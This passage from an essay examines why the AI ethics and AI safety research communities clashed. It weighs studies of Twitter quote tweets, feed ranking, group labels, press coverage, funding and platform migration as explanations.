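Roytburg and Miller found that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between AI ethics and AI safety research. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7 percent.

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not what they write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined that question, and they distinguish four ways in which a paper can treat the other field:

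- radical confrontation, which tries to discredit it;
- disengagement, which leaves its arguments alone;
- compartmentalised coexistence, which puts both fields' concerns next to each other without working out how they conflict;
- critical bridging, which sets out the disagreements and looks for problems the fields can work on together.

They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, including every paper from the two main ethics conferences. A language model read the 3,536 papers whose full text they could get and scored each from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of those papers, 95.4 percent fell under disengagement. The other 163 fell under coexistence (72), bridging (59) or confrontation (32).

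Some of the disengaged papers mention the other field in passing, but three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to it. "Radical confrontation" is also a broad category because the scores don't measure tone. A polite paper that discusses the other field at length and rejects its approach would qualify, so fewer than 32 papers may be openly hostile. The two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, but only 100 of those came from the large disengaged group, so the model could have missed some confrontational papers. It would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result.

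The research record suggests that most people in each field did not know the other through its work. An ethics researcher who never read safety papers would have known AI safety mainly from open letters, headlines and her Twitter feed. But Twitter did not necessarily create the hostility. The same person can write a calm paper and a furious post on the same day, and a conference reviewer would have struck out Bender's advice to pull the mask off "AI bros". Some of the sharpest attacks also appeared in magazines.

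### Quote tweets

Quote tweets are the most obvious candidate for what Twitter added, because they let someone show an opponent's worst sentence to a friendly audience. Twitter introduced its built-in version in April 2015 after users had asked for a way to criticise a post while sharing it. People still used it that way years later. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) reports that users who quote Joe Biden or Elon Musk almost never retweet them. In *Quoting is not Citing* (2021), most quotes of the posts examined reframed them to criticise officials and their handling of a crisis.

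Earlier evidence points the other way. *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016) found that quotes in political conversations contained more agreement and much less disagreement than replies did. However, the people who labelled the tweets often differed about what counted as disagreement, and quoting was new, so users may have become more hostile later. According to the study, far more people also see a quote than a reply, so a quote can do more damage even if it is politer.

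Removing the quote-tweet button would not stop people from sharing their opponents' posts to criticize them. Calais Guerra, Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Antagonism also Flows through Retweets*, studied five years of Brazilian tweets about politics and sport. They found that rival groups could retweet each other more often than they retweeted neutral groups, partly because they dug up rivals' old posts to mock them. Bender's screenshots of the pause letter would have worked on any platform, and they showed her readers much more of the letter than an ordinary quote tweet would have.

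None of these studies randomly assigned access to the quote function, so they can't show how much hostility it causes. The clashes over AI don't show this either, because the best-known attacks were threads, essays and interviews.

### Rewards for anger

Angry posts may also spread because other users reward them. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues examined more than 500,000 tweets on three divisive American issues. Each additional word expressing both emotion and moral judgement was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje and colleagues studied 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American politicians and news outlets. Each word referring to the other political side was associated with a 67 percent increase in the odds that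 someone would share the post.

Both results are correlations. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that accounts that write angrily may have followers who like anger. They add that attempts to replicate the findings about emotional language had mixed results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that political posts got more likes and shares than other posts, but that hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. If that is right, people were rewarded for posting about politics, whether or not their posts were hostile.

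Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender seem to have gained followers suddenly in 2023 because they joined the dispute. It is unclear whether anger helped, because Narayanan's criticism of the pause letter was patient and Bender's was scathing.

### The ranked feed

Milli and colleagues came closest to testing the feed that people were using when the clashes peaked. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking software would have shown them, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

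The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary) overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about it, by 0.17. Readers rated the political tweets that the software picked as less worth seeing than the newest ones. Stuart Russell's research centre paid for the study and Narayanan gave feedback on it, so it had help from both sides of the AI dispute.

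These were people's reactions moments after reading a single tweet. To see whether the effect builds up, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. The extension pushed down posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democracy for some users and added more of them for others. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing less hostility raised the rating by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in partisan hostility in the United States.

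In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of X's own ranking, randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on how people felt about the two parties. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those moved to the ranked one followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users tended to keep following such accounts even after the ranking was switched off. The people moved to the ranked feed also became somewhat more conservative in their opinions on policy and current events.

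The experiments' results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile material, cutting it by 91 percent in one group. Gauthier and colleagues switched the whole ranking system, which alters many other things too. Together with Milli's results, these experiments suggest that the software picked angrier posts and that seeing a lot of hostility makes people feel colder towards opponents for a while. But there is no good evidence that ordinary use of the ranked feed made people dislike the other party more over a summer.

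All three experiments concern American party politics, so only some of their findings carry over to AI. Milli's finding about anger probably does, because it covers tweets on every subject. The findings about warmth towards opponents are less certain to apply. Most Americans have long belonged to or leaned towards one party, and they rarely need anything from the other. AI researchers have to hire each other's students, attend the same conferences and review each other's papers, which gives them a reason to be civil but can also make a public insult hurt more.

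The finding about following could matter most in a small field. If ranking introduced a student to one camp's fiercest critics and she followed them, she would keep seeing their posts whichever feed she used. Milli's results suggest that the software would promote a post like Gebru's thread about Bengio, since it attacked a famous member of the other camp and reproduced a racist email. But nobody outside the company knows how many people saw the thread because of the ranking.

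### Labels

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people will favour their own group even when almost nothing defines it. Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told British schoolboys they had been grouped by their taste in abstract paintings. The boys then gave more money to anonymous members of their own group, though they gained nothing themselves. AI ethics and AI safety are much more meaningful labels than a preference for one painter over another.

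Bristow and colleagues describe a further danger that political scientists call sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions line up with a single identity. Sorting leaves fewer people with the mixture of views that lets them explain each side to the other. Gary Marcus was one of these people, but after he signed the pause letter, some critics on Twitter treated him as a typical safety advocate.

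The labels "TESCREAL" and "doomer" made this kind of sorting quicker, and they were short enough to suit short posts. But the habit did not start on Twitter, as Baum's terms "presentists" and "futurists" show.

### Reporters

Journalists helped turn posts into news. In an experiment published in 2018, Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux showed 212 American journalists news items that looked like either tweets or Associated Press headlines. Journalists who rarely used Twitter for work rated the tweets as less newsworthy than the headlines, while those who used it routinely rated the two about the same.

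News sites summarised LeCun's argument with Gebru within days, and several reproduced Bender's thread on the pause letter at length. Such coverage could leave out qualifications, as the report on Gebru's thread about Bengio did.

Reporters also started arguments without Twitter, as Jake Tapper did when he asked Hinton about Google's whistleblowers. Bristow and colleagues think traditional and social media both overstated the conflict. They note that stories about extinction attract readers, so publishers profited from both the warnings and the dispute that followed.

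### Explanations that don't need Twitter

Money divided the camps before any of these clashes, since they mostly relied on different donors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say funding may be one of the main causes of confrontation, but they did not measure its effect. Funding explains some of the resentment but is a weaker explanation for beliefs, because Hinton and Bengio had long, successful careers before they took up existential risk and did not need grants from effective altruists.

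Another possibility is that the two sides have different ideas of what counts as knowledge. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that AI safety is mostly functionalist, meaning its researchers judge a system by what it does. If a model passes a good test of reasoning, a functionalist is inclined to say it reasons. She describes AI ethics as mostly constructivist, meaning its researchers treat knowledge as something people build together in a particular society. They therefore ask who wrote the test, what its writers left out and who will use the model. Johnson thinks money and rivalry contributed to the split but do not explain it on their own.

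Johnson's account fits the dispute over the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute treated GPT-4's performance as evidence of intelligence and Bender did not. It fits other cases badly. ProPublica took a strongly functionalist approach when it judged court software by its output. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, and Gebru trained as an engineer. Johnson offers the distinction as one of several ways to understand the clashes.

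Politics probably affected how people argued more than what they believed. The political gap that Aaronson described helps explain why charges of racism and complaints about "the woke" came up so quickly. But as Bristow and colleagues point out, both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't.

The simplest explanation is that the camps disagree about the facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares arguments about AI that different speakers made separately. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral, which made it the most polarized subject in the collection. On jobs, 66 of 120 conclusions were optimistic and 36 pessimistic. The paper then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and identified the points where their reasoning diverged. It found 19,499 such points for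 existential risk, about two per pair, compared with about two for every three pairs on jobs.

Longer arguments have more places to diverge, so those counts shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, the speakers were not answering each other, and no feed had selected their opponents. People who think AI may kill everyone and people who think this is a fantasy would have disagreed on any platform. This disagreement doesn't explain the insults, because scientists often disagree about important facts without accusing each other of eugenics.

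### Mastodon and Bluesky

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many ethics researchers began posting on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and DAIR set up its own server. Many later joined Bluesky, which looks and works much like the old Twitter. There is no reliable count of how many left Twitter. Gebru and Bender kept posting there through the clashes of spring 2023, so the departure was gradual.

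Gebru's thread about Bengio, which used the label "TESCREAL", was also well received on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order and had no quote function in 2023. If the hostility depended on ranking and quoting, the quarrel should have been milder there. One thread proves little, but it shows that such a label can catch on without either feature.

The largest study of multiple platforms is also the hardest to interpret because it never compared its Twitter and Bluesky data with each other. Brooks and Dupuis (2025) collected about 400,000 tweets and 500,000 Bluesky posts for *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, a November 2025 post on an effective altruism forum.

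To study the tweets, Brooks picked about 50 accounts that he thought discussed AI well, used their follow lists to find others, and left out anyone with more than 300,000 followers. He took up to 1,000 recent tweets from each of the top 740 or so accounts, all posted after 1 March 2023. A language model summarised each person's views and sorted the accounts into five groups. Two were worried about catastrophe, one wanted to build AI as fast as possible, and one wanted companies to release their models openly. The fifth were sceptics who thought that human-level AI was not close and that present harms deserved more attention.

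This method would find few ethics researchers if the first 50 accounts did not follow them, and it would miss anyone who had stopped posting before March 2023. It also groups people who study racial bias with engineers who merely think language models have reached their limits. It records people's beliefs about AI but does not measure how they treated each other.

Dupuis compared Bluesky with Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, as stand-ins for the American left and right. He had GPT-5 extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each. He reported that 64 percent of the claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15 percent on Truth Social. A commenter objected that the chart seemed to put 64 percent of Bluesky's claims under "somewhat negative" and only 15 percent under "very negative". Dupuis called this a good point and described the work as "fairly low-effort and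 exploratory". He remained confident that Bluesky had hardly any pro-AI posts, and said he had struggled to find any when he searched by hand.

Brooks and Dupuis also found that Bluesky users mostly ridiculed concerns about AI safety, while some Truth Social users cited Yudkowsky in good faith. Users of both networks distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance. But these users were members of the public rather than ethics researchers, and GPT-5 sometimes misread jokes as sincere opinions. At most, the comparison suggests that contempt for AI safety was popular on a platform that Musk did not own. People who chose Bluesky may already have held that attitude.

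Moving to different networks could have reduced direct clashes by making it harder for the two camps to reply to each other. It could also have worsened each camp's picture of the other, if only screenshots of the most offensive posts crossed over. Nobody has tested either idea.

### The missing records

Twitter opened its full archive to academic researchers in January 2021 and ended free access in 2023, as the argument between the two camps reached its height. The Warwick team had downloaded its conversations about "Stochastic Parrots" before then. *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) also uses tweets about AI ethics, but only from 2015 to 2022, so it stops before the pause letter. It extracts topics and the stories people told about them, and notes that most research with Twitter data looks at popular subjects and changes in mood. Neither kind of analysis would show whether a safety researcher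 insulted an ethics researcher or the other way round.

Even with the earlier access to Twitter's data, outsiders could not see how many people the ranking software had shown a post to, or why. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so to add hostile posts to a participant's feed, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. Posts that people deleted after a quarrel may be permanently lost.

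A useful study would start with a list of several hundred people from both camps and collect every reply and quote between them from 2020 to 2024. Researchers could then count the insults in each direction to test Häggström's claim properly. They could also compare hostile and polite posts by the same person to see whether the hostile ones reached more people and whether Twitter's ranking was responsible. X would have to release the viewing figures for that comparison.
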